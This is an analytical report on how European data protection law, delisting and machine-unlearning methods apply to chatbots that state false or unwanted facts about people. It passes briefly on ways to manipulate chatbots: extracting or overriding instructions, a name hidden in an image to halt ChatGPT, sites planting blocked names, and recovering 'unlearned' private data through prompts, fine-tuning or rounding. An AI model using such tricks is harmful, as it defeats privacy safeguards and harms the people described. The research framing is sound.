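The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has made the most serious argument for providers. In an April 2024 consultation on generative AI, it took the view that a model's purpose determines how accurate its outputs must be. (UK law has kept the GDPR's wording on accuracy.) A model that helps game designers invent storylines does not need to be accurate about people, while one that summarises customer complaints for a company does. The ICO also said that developers should tell the businesses and people who use a model how reliable it is, and prevent uses for which it is not accurate enough.

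This follows the wording of Article 5. The difficulty is who defines the purpose of a chatbot that answers anything. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to use output about a person for important decisions such as housing, so the company could say that checking tenants was never the purpose. But a provider that lets its chatbot answer "Who is Marta Keel?" in the tone of an encyclopaedia has given it the purpose of informing people about her, whatever the terms say. The taskforce's concern about how users understand the answers and the ICO's concern about purpose then lead to the same result. (Canada's Privacy Commissioner has made findings on the accuracy of both Google Search and ChatGPT.)

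A defence based on warnings did succeed in an American case. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about gun rights, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. ChatGPT generated a false statement that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v OpenAI* on 19 May 2025.

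The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. Riehl had received warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and a reply that it could not open the link he gave it. He soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The judge also found no negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. As a public figure, Walters had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and he could not. He also conceded that he had suffered no loss.

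Almost none of these points would decide a claim under the GDPR. A person who wants data corrected does not have to prove fault, publication or damage, and public figures have the same right to accurate data as anybody else. The reader's belief also matters less, because the duty concerns the data and not its effect on one journalist. The practical outcome might still be similar. If a wrong answer appeared in one chat and never returned, there is little to correct, and the person it described would have to show damage to claim compensation.

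### How often models get people wrong

Whether precautions are reasonable depends partly on how often errors occur. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model gave false information in 33% of cases and o4-mini in 48% on PersonQA, the company's own test of public facts about people. Those models are now old, and results have improved unevenly since.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked several models 2,925 questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate to choose from, so random guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. Combining the paper's rates for two groups of questions gives overall error rates of about 10% for a GPT model on a high setting, 24% for a Claude model on a low one and 37% for a DeepSeek model on a low one. When at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%, the GPT model's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1% and the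 DeepSeek model's from 38.4% to 27.8%.

Open questions list no possible answers, so the model has no wrong ones to avoid but also cannot recognise the right one. *FactNet* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, simple questions without web access. On English questions about relations between people and organisations, it was wrong 31.7% of the time and declined to answer only 2.5% of the time. Dates were also among the facts it most often got wrong, which fits the birthday complaint.

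None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026 or people as obscure as a school bookkeeper. Errors are probably more frequent for her, since *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about subjects that are rare in their training data. A system that searches first should make fewer errors, although the summary of the dolphin article and the Munich overview both contained errors even though the systems had sources.

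A model can also decline to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do. On a general knowledge test that The Decoder reported on, GPT-5.5 gave the right answer 57% of the time, more often than any other model. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of declining to answer, so roughly 37% of all its answers were false. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer to only 36% of the questions it did not get right. The two companies had trained their models to guess at very different rates, so developers have considerable control over guessing. For a private person about whom a model has little information, "I have no reliable information about her" is an accurate answer, and the landlord can still run a search.

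## When a search result or an answer about a person must be removed

Marta Keel's best option is to ask Google to stop showing the *Gazette* article in searches for her name because it harms her now. European law gives her several grounds for this request, but Google may refuse if the public has a strong enough interest in finding the page.

### The grounds for a request

Article 17 of the GDPR lists six grounds for erasing personal data. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, discusses how each applies to search engines in its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020).

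| Ground | How it works for a search result | Marta Keel |
|---|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data | The page is out of date, like a firm's website that still lists somebody who has left | Arguable, since the case is over |
| The person withdraws consent | Hardly ever, because search engines do not ask for consent | No |
| The person objects | The person gives reasons connected with their own situation | Yes |
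| The processing is unlawful | The company has no legal basis, or a court has prohibited the listing | Possibly, under *GC and Others* |
| The law requires erasure | A court order or a statutory time limit applies | No |
| An online service collected the data from a child | Few cases, because a child can simply object | No |

The EDPB prefers objection as the basis for delisting. Under the 1995 directive, people who objected had to show "compelling legitimate grounds". The GDPR moved that burden to the company, so Marta Keel only has to describe her situation. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet for search companies, describes this as a presumption in the person's favour. She is in a much better position than the investment managers in *TU and RE*, who said the articles about them were false and had to produce evidence. Someone who objects and also claims the information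 is false presumably has to prove only the claim of falsehood.

Article 17 also has five exceptions, but the EDPB thinks most of them rarely suit a search engine. For example, people can still find a delisted page with other search words, so it is hard to see why the public health exception would require Google to show it for somebody's name. Google will usually rely on the exception for freedom of expression and information.

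### The criteria applied to the acquittal

The EDPB gives a few examples of what to weigh. It also still uses thirteen criteria from *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014), which its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted six months after *Google Spain*. No single criterion decides a case.

One criterion is whether the person has a role in public life. The Working Party gives politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions as examples, and suggests asking whether the information would protect the public against improper conduct. Marta Keel looked after a school's money, so parents had good reason to read about the charge in 2015. But she held no public office, and since the court acquitted her, the article no longer helps protect the public against improper conduct.

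The age of the information also favours her, mainly because of what has happened since. A ten-year-old report of a minister taking bribes may still be worth finding. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*, a public explanation of its criteria, includes an example very close to her case, in which a report about an upcoming trial may go out of date more quickly if the trial ends without a conviction.

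Google's best argument is that the information relates to Marta Keel's work. The Article 29 Working Party considers information more likely to be relevant if it relates to the person's current job, and asks whether they still do the same work. Even if Keel now keeps another school's accounts, Google would have to explain why her employer needs to see the accusation without learning that a court rejected it. Google also gives weight to journalists' judgement about what is newsworthy, especially for recent articles. The Working Party accepts this as a factor but not as a sufficient reason to refuse removal.

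The authorities are more willing to order delisting for minor offences that happened long ago than for serious recent ones. They wrote this criterion for people who had committed offences, and someone who committed none should have at least as strong a claim. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, its regular report on removals, describes a request from an Austrian whose prosecution over nationalist song lyrics had ended without a trial. Google said it removed all twelve links because the person had been a student with no political activity, so the example does not show how much weight it gave to the dropped case.

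The sensitivity criterion does little to help her, because a theft charge is not sensitive data in the legal sense. It would matter if the *Gazette* had mentioned, for example, that she was being treated for depression at the time.

Finally, she does not have to prove harm, but evidence of it counts strongly in her favour. The EDPB gives the example of a search result that puts somebody at a disadvantage when applying for jobs, and losing a flat is much the same. Not having to prove harm helps her, because landlords rarely tell unsuccessful applicants what they found on Google.

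Together, the criteria fairly clearly favour removing the link. The EDPB's factsheet says a search company may refuse to delist results about a recent corruption scandal involving a senior official, but should delist a company directory that still names an employee who left ten years ago. Marta Keel's case is more serious than the directory example, but much closer to it than to the scandal.

### How many requests succeed

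From 29 May 2014 to 16 February 2025, Google received 1,728,375 requests to remove 6,809,234 links. It removed 3,028,798 of the links, or 51.3% of those it had decided on. The percentage excludes links still under review and links for which Google had asked for more information. It measures links rather than requesters, and one person can submit many links and have only some removed. By January 2018, 1% of requesters had submitted about a fifth of all the links.

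Removal requests to Google rose from about 119,000 in the year to mid-February 2020 to about 178,000 in the year to mid-February 2025. In Poland, they rose from roughly 13,800 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, and Google approved about half, according to Polskie Radio.

Google says that its staff review each request by hand and briefly explain refusals. But Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that a Milan court found Google relied on overly standardised, automated replies that did not properly comply with the rules on erasure and objection. The court ordered Google to change its process, in a collective case brought by members of the digital rights association Algopolio.

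### Why the remedy is mild for a link and not for a model

The criteria mostly describe the person and the information, so a company could apply them to a chatbot's answer almost unchanged. The remedy is harder to transfer. Delisting is a mild measure because Google removes one link only from searches on the person's name and leaves the page online. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) describes the effect as restoring some "practical obscurity", since a stranger who knows only the name is less likely to come across the information.

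**A request about a model can't name a link.** Google's form asks for the exact address of each page, and the Article 29 Working Party expects the same, so Google doesn't have to work out which pages a request covers. Model weights have no equivalent because, as Staufer notes, nothing in them connects a fact to the page it came from. Marta Keel would have to describe a fact, such as "that I was charged with theft", and the company would have to decide which sentences express it. "She left her job after a police investigation" probably does. "A court cleared her of theft in 2016" also does, since it tells the landlord that she stood trial, but she might well want that sentence to appear.

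**The fact can surface under many prompts.** For a search engine, the rule covers searches on the name, and the Working Party extends it to other spellings, family names and nicknames that the person can show are theirs. A search for "school bookkeeper theft trial" may still bring up the *Gazette*. This distinction is fairly easy to apply because a search is only a few words. A chatbot conversation can include a person's name without the user asking about it directly. The landlord might upload Marta Keel's rental application and ask whether there is anything he should know. Or he might ask which local bookkeepers have faced theft charges and, two messages later, whether one of them is his applicant.

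A sensible equivalent would cover any answer that connects the charge to her when the user already has her name, however the name got into the conversation. It would not cover answers to general questions about thefts from schools, although such an answer could still name her. This rule would address the *Google Spain* judges' concern about strangers building a profile from a name.

**A chatbot's answer may not show that something was left out.** If Google removes the *Gazette* link, the landlord still sees a list of results and can look elsewhere. Microsoft says Bing also notifies users when it has removed results. A chatbot that leaves out the charge writes a shorter paragraph about a bookkeeper who runs ten-kilometre races. The *Gazette* article is still online, but the answer gives the landlord no reason to look for it.

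Telling users about a removal is also difficult. The Working Party objected to notices that appear only where a company has removed something, because readers would guess that the person had asked for the removal. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Marta Keel but answers questions about her neighbours would have the same effect, and the landlord might suspect something worse than an acquittal. The Working Party recommended a general statement that appears permanently on the search engine's pages. A chatbot could also state permanently that answers about people may omit information for legal reasons, but readers still wouldn't know whether a particular answer omits anything.

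Search companies sometimes have to do more than delist. The EDPB's example is that a search engine that stops respecting a publisher's instructions to crawlers would have to erase the page's URL from its index completely. By analogy, a developer that trained on pages whose publishers had told crawlers to stay away would have a weaker case for a mild remedy than one that had respected their instructions.

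### Whether a delisted page can feed an AI summary

Suppose Google grants the request, and the landlord searches for "Marta Keel" the next day. The *Gazette* article no longer appears in the results, but the system that wrote the AI summary above them may have received the article as input.

This is possible because delisting leaves the page in the index. According to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews*, Google's Gemini models write the summaries from indexed pages, and the system sends out several related searches instead of only the one the user typed, which Google calls "query fan-out". If one of the extra searches were "primary school theft charge 2015", the article would be a lawful result because the search does not contain her name. The model could then use the article in a paragraph about her. Google could prevent this by checking the pages its system fetches against the removals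 for the name the user typed. These sources contain no public evidence that delisted pages get into summaries this way, so the risk is inferred from the design.

Google's explanation of delisting says that Google restricts access to a delisted address on "all Google Search services" for users it believes to be in the requester's country. It does not mention AI Overviews or Gemini. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, so the restriction seems to cover a link to the *Gazette* underneath a summary. It is less clear whether it covers a sentence based on the article with no link, or the separate Gemini chatbot. The EDPB's June 2026 factsheet does not mention AI summaries either, although a Munich court had ruled on one the month before.

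The law seems clearer than the statements. If Google cannot justify a link to the *Gazette* on a search for her name, it can hardly justify a paragraph that gives the same information more prominently. Google could reply that the Court of Justice required it to remove links from a "list of results", and that a summary is something else. But the Working Party read the judgment as covering the search engine's whole operation, and wanted removals to be hard to circumvent. It was writing about Google's practice of removing links from national sites such as google.fr but not from google.com. The same reasoning applies more strongly when Google removes a link from a results page but leaves the information in a summary on that page.

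A company could better defend itself by claiming the protection a newspaper has, since LG München I treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. But under the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in *M.L. and W.W. v Germany* (2018), an automatic summary of a private person's past should be treated like a search result. The court held that a request to erase an article from its publisher's site may turn out differently from a request to a search engine, because publishing is at the heart of what freedom of expression protects, while a search engine mainly helps people find whatever exists about a person and so build a profile. A chatbot writes text as a newspaper does, but nobody at the company has investigated the story or decided that it deserves to be told.

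A search engine company that puts its own summary at the top of the page now produces and presents information, so the authorities will probably have to revise their guidelines. In 2020 the EDPB explained that laws requiring publication hardly ever apply to search engine providers because they "do not produce or present information".

A person chooses which search engines to write to, and a removal by one does not bind the others. Nor does a search company have to pass the request on, since the EDPB considers that the GDPR's duty to inform others who reuse published data does not apply to search engines that index other people's pages. Marta Keel would therefore have to write to Google, to Microsoft and to every company whose chatbot searches the web. The Working Party said in 2014 that people could use the ruling against other intermediaries if the same conditions were met, which leaves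 room for requests to chatbot companies. A newspaper's own search box would normally be exempt because it searches one site and cannot produce a full profile, but a chatbot that searches the whole web can produce one.

In June 2026 the UK's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search results, and Google said it would offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. So Google can list a page in search results without using it in AI Overviews. But only the *Gazette*, not Marta Keel, can ask for this, and it has no particular reason to. GESTE's *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) records that Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, so people there have faced the same situation since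 then.

### The objection that removal distorts the public record

Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025), in *The Right to Be Remembered*, argue that people should worry less about what AI systems remember and more about what they leave out. A language model merges its sources into one fluent answer, and readers seldom notice what is missing. A few companies therefore decide what the public can easily know. People with a small online presence and scientists who publish in less widely read languages are the most likely to be left out.

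Some critics see the right to erasure as a direct threat to accurate models, because it can require a company to delete true information just because somebody objects. They compare cutting data out of a trained model to a "lobotomy", since current methods risk damaging the rest of its knowledge. They acknowledge that the GDPR has exceptions for freedom of expression and historical research, but conclude that society's interest in a complete record should generally outweigh an individual's claim to erasure.

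Part of this is persuasive. Delisting is mild only if the page stays online, and the paper cites estimates that the median web address stops working after about a decade. If the *Gazette* closes its website, a model trained on it may be one of the few places where a trace of the 2015 report survives. Delisting also has a drawback that its supporters accept. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* lists three groups whose freedom delisting can restrict: publishers, who become harder to find; readers, who have a right to receive information; and the search company, whose ordered list may count as expression.

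But the proposal does not account for how much the existing test already protects. Google refused to delist eleven links about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice, and four about a requester's part in important historical events in South America. It has kept nearly half of the links it has decided on. The paper's argument is strongest for the dead, whose life stories it proposes that developers build into models, but the GDPR gives the dead no right to erasure. The EDPB's guidelines treat web archives such as archive.org as search engines, but an archive can remove a page from the results for a person's name and still keep the page.

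The exception for historical research is narrower than the paper suggests. The EDPB holds that the company itself must be pursuing the research, so a company selling a chatbot to landlords could not claim the exception by calling the chatbot an archive. Having some historians among its users is not enough, although their interest counts in the general balancing of interests.

Keeping the charge also would not make the model's account of Marta Keel more truthful if the acquittal is still missing. Zhavoronkov and colleagues want models to indicate when they have no reliable answer. By that standard, a chatbot that has information about a charge but not the verdict should either find the verdict or leave the case out.

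Their objection does hold against one remedy, removing Marta Keel's case from the model altogether. A historian studying how often courts acquit school staff accused of theft has a good reason to want the case included, but does not need her name. If a company blocks the charge only in answers about Keel, the historian can still use the case.

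## What correction and removal mean inside a language model

A company could block the theft charge only in answers about Marta Keel, which would leave the model's weights unchanged. It could instead train a new model without the *Gazette* article, try to remove the fact from the existing weights, or have the chatbot look her up each time. None of these is as simple as deleting an entry from an index.

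### One deletion and one check

A search index stores the address of the *Gazette* article in some lists. Google can delete the address from all of them, or keep it and add a rule that drops it from searches for "Marta Keel". Somebody can then check the change by searching for her name. The software applies the same rule every time, so a second check adds very little. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the *Gazette* takes the page down, the entry disappears by itself once the engine's stored copy expires.

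A model trained last year does not change when the *Gazette* takes the page down. The model has no entry for its developer to delete, so the developer must first find out what the model has learned about her. Checking the training data is not enough, because a model memorises only part of it. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rectification and erasure in machine learning, cites 2026 guidance in which the French data protection authority, the CNIL, tells companies to examine the model itself. The CNIL also accepts that companies generally cannot yet identify a particular person in a model, and Graßhoff and colleagues worry that companies will use this concession to refuse every request. Staufer proposes listing what to remove for each person by testing which facts the model links to their name.

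### Leaving the article out and training again

The most thorough method is to delete the article from the training data and train a new model from random weights. The new model will learn nothing from the article, provided the developer has found every copy. The developer might miss a rewritten version on another site, or a forum post about "the bookkeeper at the harbour school".

Retraining is expensive and slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, Meta trained its first LLaMA model between December 2022 and February 2023, which is longer than the month the GDPR normally allows for answering a request. A developer could collect requests and leave the data they cover out of its next model, but the old model would keep answering questions in the meantime.

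Lawyers disagree about whether a person can insist on full retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues quote a 2023 article by Juliussen and two co-authors, who argue that Article 17 entitles people to it because no other method comes with a theoretical proof. The CNIL says a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much.

Retraining also doesn't fix a criminal conviction that the model made up, since no document in the training data caused it. A new model trained on even less information about Marta Keel might be more likely to invent things about her.

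### Training in separable parts

A developer can prepare a model in advance so that retraining takes less computation. The best-known scheme, SISA, splits the training data into separate parts called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. It also divides each shard into slices and saves the weights after training on each slice.

Suppose there are 20 shards of ten slices each, and the *Gazette* article is in the seventh slice of one shard. The developer deletes the article, goes back to the weights it saved after the sixth slice, and retrains on the last four slices. That repeats 4 of the 200 slices, or 2% of the original training, and none of the resulting models has been trained on the article.

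Researchers call this exact unlearning. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering research up to late August 2026, defines unlearning as exact if it produces each possible set with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data. Matching a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions is not enough. With SISA, the assurance comes from the procedure rather than from the model's answers.

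However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the text, and all twenty have to run for every answer. Zhang and colleagues add that the speed-up may reduce fairness, and that they knew of no industrial use of unlearning methods. A developer can reduce retraining further by grouping the texts most likely to attract requests, such as local crime reports. But if three sites reworded the *Gazette*'s story, the copies may be in three shards, and the developer has to redo part of the training for each. The developer also has to choose SISA before training, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

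### Pushing a fact out of finished weights

For existing models, most research concerns approximate unlearning, which continues the training for a short time with a different goal. The survey gives a general form for that goal, which in simpler symbols is:

*J*(*w*) = *a* · *F*(*w*) + *b* · *R*(*w*) + *c* · *D*(*w*, *w*₀)

Here *w* is the model's weights and *w*₀ is the weights before unlearning. *F* is low when the model has forgotten the target, *R* is the average training penalty on text the model should still handle well, and *D* measures how far *w* has moved from *w*₀. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each term, and the program adjusts *w* to make *J* small.

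The simplest method, gradient ascent, in effect runs training in reverse on the text to forget. It takes *F* to be minus the average training penalty on that text, where the penalty is −log *p*. If unlearning lowers the probability of "theft" after "prosecutors charged Marta Keel with" from 0.5 to 0.01, *F* falls from −0.7 to −4.6.

*F* can keep falling indefinitely because −log *p* has no upper limit. Minimising *F* alone would keep damaging the weights long after the model had lost the fact, so most methods need *R* or *D*. One popular variant, negative preference optimisation, gives a text less weight as its probability falls. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", and some scramble the internal signals that the text produces.

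The survey describes a test with invented authors in which increasing the weight on *R* at first improved both forgetting and general ability, and further increases made forgetting worse. This tuning takes far less computation than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the fact is gone.

### Forgotten facts that come back

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether private information removed from a language model can be recovered. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained two models, of seven and eight billion weights, until both could recite every detail, then used five methods to remove selected details.

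After one form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, which earned it a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers then used its probabilities to recover the postcodes. A Canadian postcode alternates letters and digits, so at each position they considered only letters or only digits and picked the *least* probable one. This recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes, because gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the very bottom.

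The postcode test covered only five people and its score counts matching characters, so the exact figure matters less than the comparison with a model that had never seen the deleted details. The same trick did not change that model's postcode score. The "I don't know" method also did badly. Its forgetting score for years of birth was 82% when the researchers asked directly, but 3% when they allowed only plausible digits and took the most probable. Negative preference optimisation did better, though a wider search still came closer to the deleted postcodes than random guessing did.

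These attacks need the model's internal probabilities, which the landlord cannot see in a chat window. They matter for models that anyone can download, and for a regulator's auditor checking a company's claims.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included attacks that need less access. The researchers trained a small LLaMA model on news articles and on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that a US regulator had published. They compared 19 unlearning methods, giving each a fifth of the personal details to remove. They then asked the model for those details, first directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and finally after briefly training it on 50 examples. The table shows how often the model gave the right detail, and the last column gives its score on questions about unrelated news.

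| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After brief training | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| Trained to prefer another reply | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Internal signals scrambled | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

On direct questions, all three methods look as good as retraining. But a few examples in the prompt, which any user can type, completely undid the method that trained the model to prefer another reply. Gradient ascent still worked when the prompt included the examples, but it lost most of its effect after brief training. The comparison in that column is slightly unfair because the three unlearned models had ten passes over the 50 examples and the other two had only three. Even so, the gap between 54% and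 13% is hard to explain unless much of the information had stayed in the weights. Some other methods increased the leak, including one that trained the model on substitute answers and raised the leak on direct questions to 41%.

A forgotten fact can also return without an attack. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) mentions a study in which further training on a small, unrelated dataset brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. Companies also round the weights of finished models to save memory, which engineers call quantization. Four-bit rounding allows a weight only 16 different values. Suppose the weights lie between −1.5 and 1.5, so the values are 0.2 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.44, the rounding program stores the same value for both and the change is gone. *QUAIL* (2026) puts it generally: rounding wipes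 out changes smaller than the gap between values. (A small change can survive if it happens to cross a boundary.)

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which four-bit rounding restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues recovered much less about their invented people by rounding alone, perhaps because postcodes and insurance numbers differ from general knowledge. Some newer methods are designed to withstand rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports forgetting scores that mostly stayed close to the originals at both eight and four bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes its method as robust, but rounding raised the score for remembered facts from 19.4 to 28.8 on a test with news articles. On a test with books, rounding lowered the score from 30.9 to 25.5.

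*Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making the same total change to fewer weights. If *d* is the number of weights and *k* is the number the method may alter, each change becomes √(*d*/*k*) times as large. When the method alters 1% of the weights, each change is ten times as large and more likely to survive rounding. The proposal depends on finding the weights that hold the fact.

### Damage to other knowledge

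Scrambling the model's internal signals resisted Chen and colleagues' attacks best, but it cut the model's score on news questions from 27.4 to 8.4. The score on a general knowledge test fell much less, from 52.6 to 50.5, so a company that ran only that test could easily have missed the damage. Xu and colleagues repeatedly find in the research they survey that broad tests miss harm to facts close to the deleted one. Removing the charge against Marta Keel might therefore damage what the model knows about the school or about another bookkeeper.

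The harm can also reach people with no obvious connection to the person whose data is removed. Each method in the Enron test was meant to remove only a fifth of the personal details, but the rest became just as hard to get by direct questions. After gradient ascent, the model gave 0.49% of the details it was meant to forget and 0.43% of the others. The other details it stopped giving tended to be those that had pulled the weights in similar directions to the removed details during training, with a correlation of 0.73. Who had written to whom did not predict which details these were. A company that unlearns one person's data may therefore suppress a stranger's correct details without knowing whose.

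Graßhoff and colleagues report that the damage can grow steeply as a company removes more data. They say it is unsettled how far a company could rely on this damage to refuse a request. They also describe a risk to the person who asked for the removal. Someone who can question the model before and after the change can compare the answers, and researchers have reconstructed deleted training data that way. If a developer published an update that removed only Marta Keel's case, the difference between the two versions would point to her. Combining many requests in one update should make this harder.

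### Changing one fact

Marta Keel may want a model to report her acquittal rather than say nothing. Knowledge editing aims to make this kind of correction. Some methods adjust the weights involved in a particular association, such as a person's date of birth. Others keep the original weights and store the correction in a separate component that also influences the answer. Both take much less computation than retraining.

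So a company that says it cannot correct a birth date, as OpenAI did in the Austrian complaint, is describing a limit of its own system, not of language models in general. Research methods can change a single association, but Zhang and colleagues note that related knowledge may not change with it. An edited model might say that a court acquitted Marta Keel and still answer "yes" when the landlord asks whether she has a criminal record. The old association may also remain in the model, and Xu and colleagues accept an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what is left.

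### Output filters and the blocked names

An output filter is the easiest remedy to apply and works immediately, but the information stays in the model's weights. Sometimes the filter is just an instruction. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether two famous people had met, and it described a widely reported meeting. They then added a list of approved erasure requests to its instructions, including one about these two people. This time ChatGPT declined to answer, but its explanation revealed that somebody had an approved request to remove information about the relationship. Users can also sometimes persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions or get it to repeat them.

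Filters can also block specific names. At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the conversation. Users soon found five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API. The model could still write about these people, but a separate filter in ChatGPT stopped it, so a letting agency with its own tool built on the API would have got an answer.

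Among the names ChatGPT blocked, only Hood's has a well-documented explanation. ChatGPT had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted briber, when he had exposed misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but said OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza, a board member of the Garante, had explained on X how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT delete one's data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI may have answered his request by blocking his name. Zittrain, another law professor, apparently did not know why his name was blocked.

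Many people are called David Mayer. Some users guessed that the blocked name referred to a Rothschild heir, while Techdirt suggested a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a man who used the name as an alias. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. By 3 December it had lifted the block, and ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people, according to Entrepreneur. *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the other five names still produced errors.

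A filter like this affects everyone who has the blocked name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer. People can also abuse the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer, hid the name in barely visible letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped without the user knowing why. A website could have put a blocked name in its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the site.

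Delisting is far more precise than the filter, since pages about other David Mayers stay in the results. The filter also hid the truth about Hood, including that he was the whistleblower. A better filter would detect any wording that links Marta Keel to theft and use other details to distinguish her from people with the same name. But the company would then have to keep a file on her containing the charge she wants people to stop seeing.

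### Having the model look up a correct page

The company can also have its chatbot search before answering questions about named people, and give the chatbot a page that reports the acquittal. This changes the text the model works from but not its weights. Each such question requires an extra search, and the company can update the page in minutes. This remedy suits Marta Keel if she wants people to know the full story, but not if she wants to keep the case out of conversations with landlords, because the page would include it.

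Correcting an answer through a retrieved page fails if the system does not search, or if the model departs from the page, as Gemini did with the singer's dolphins. Old copies can also remain, because a search system may divide a page into pieces, convert these into lists of numbers, index them, and store answers for reuse. Xu and colleagues warn that removing the page does not remove everything derived from it. They use the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that succeeds in one place while the fact can still be recovered from another.

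Researchers tested chatbots that remember earlier conversations. They planted secrets in 50 conversation histories and then deleted the stored conversations. In the worst case the chatbots still revealed about a fifth of the secrets, because their summaries of the conversations survived. Rewriting the summaries halved that figure, and deleting everything brought it to zero. So if a neighbour once told a chatbot about the theft charge, deleting the conversation may not stop the chatbot from revealing it.

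Some researchers are building models that keep facts in an external store and learn during training to look them up. For such a model, correcting Marta Keel's record would again take one change and a simple check, at least for the facts that are in the store.

### How many clean answers are enough

After any of these measures, she or a regulator will want to check whether it worked. One search is enough to check a search engine, but a chatbot's answers vary, so a single answer may leave out the disputed information by chance.

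Suppose that after the company's correction, 2% of answers to "Who is Marta Keel?" still say that a court convicted her of theft. If a tester asks the question 50 times in separate conversations, the chance of never seeing that claim is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

To be 95% confident that the model repeats the false claim less than 2% of the time, the tester needs 149 clean answers, the smallest *n* for which 0.98ⁿ, the chance of *n* clean answers at a 2% rate, is below 0.05. If one answer repeats the claim, the tester needs 236 answers in total, with no second failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean answers.

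Whether 2% is acceptable depends partly on how many people ask. If 20 landlords and employers ask about her in a year, the chance that at least one of them reads about the conviction is about 33%. If people ask about a politician a million times a year, a 2% rate produces 20,000 false answers.

The calculation assumes that every answer is an independent draw and that the test question resembles what people really ask. If a company stores answers for reuse, it may return the same one 149 times, which is little more evidence than returning it once. The false claim might also be rare after "Who is Marta Keel?" and common after "Can I trust Marta Keel with money?", so a tester should vary the wording, include a few leading questions, and repeat the test after every update. Because the company can run thousands of prompts automatically and Marta Keel would have to type them, it makes sense for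 the company to do the test and for the regulator to ask for a record of it.

Even 2,995 clean answers don't show that the information is gone from the chatbot's weights. In the postcode experiment, the model's answers were all clean, but its weights still held nearly all the information that was supposed to have been deleted.

### What could count as erasure or rectification

The GDPR does not say what a company must do to a model to erase or rectify data in it. A strict reader would ask whether the data is still there, and a lenient one whether anybody can still get it. The methods come out differently:

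| Method | Erasure of what the model learned | Rectification of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the text | Yes, in the new model | Only if the text caused the error |
| Separable shards | Yes | Only if the text caused the error |
| Approximate unlearning | Arguable, if it survives recovery tests | Weak, since it supplies no correct fact |
| Editing one fact | Doubtful | Yes, if the correction holds in other wordings |
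| Output filter | No, but it resembles delisting | It stops the false answer and corrects nothing |
| Retrieving a correct page | No | Plausible, like adding a statement to a file |

Graßhoff and colleagues report that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers retraining the best way to comply but accepts filters when all other measures would be disproportionate. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a filter alone is enough, because the data remains in the model.

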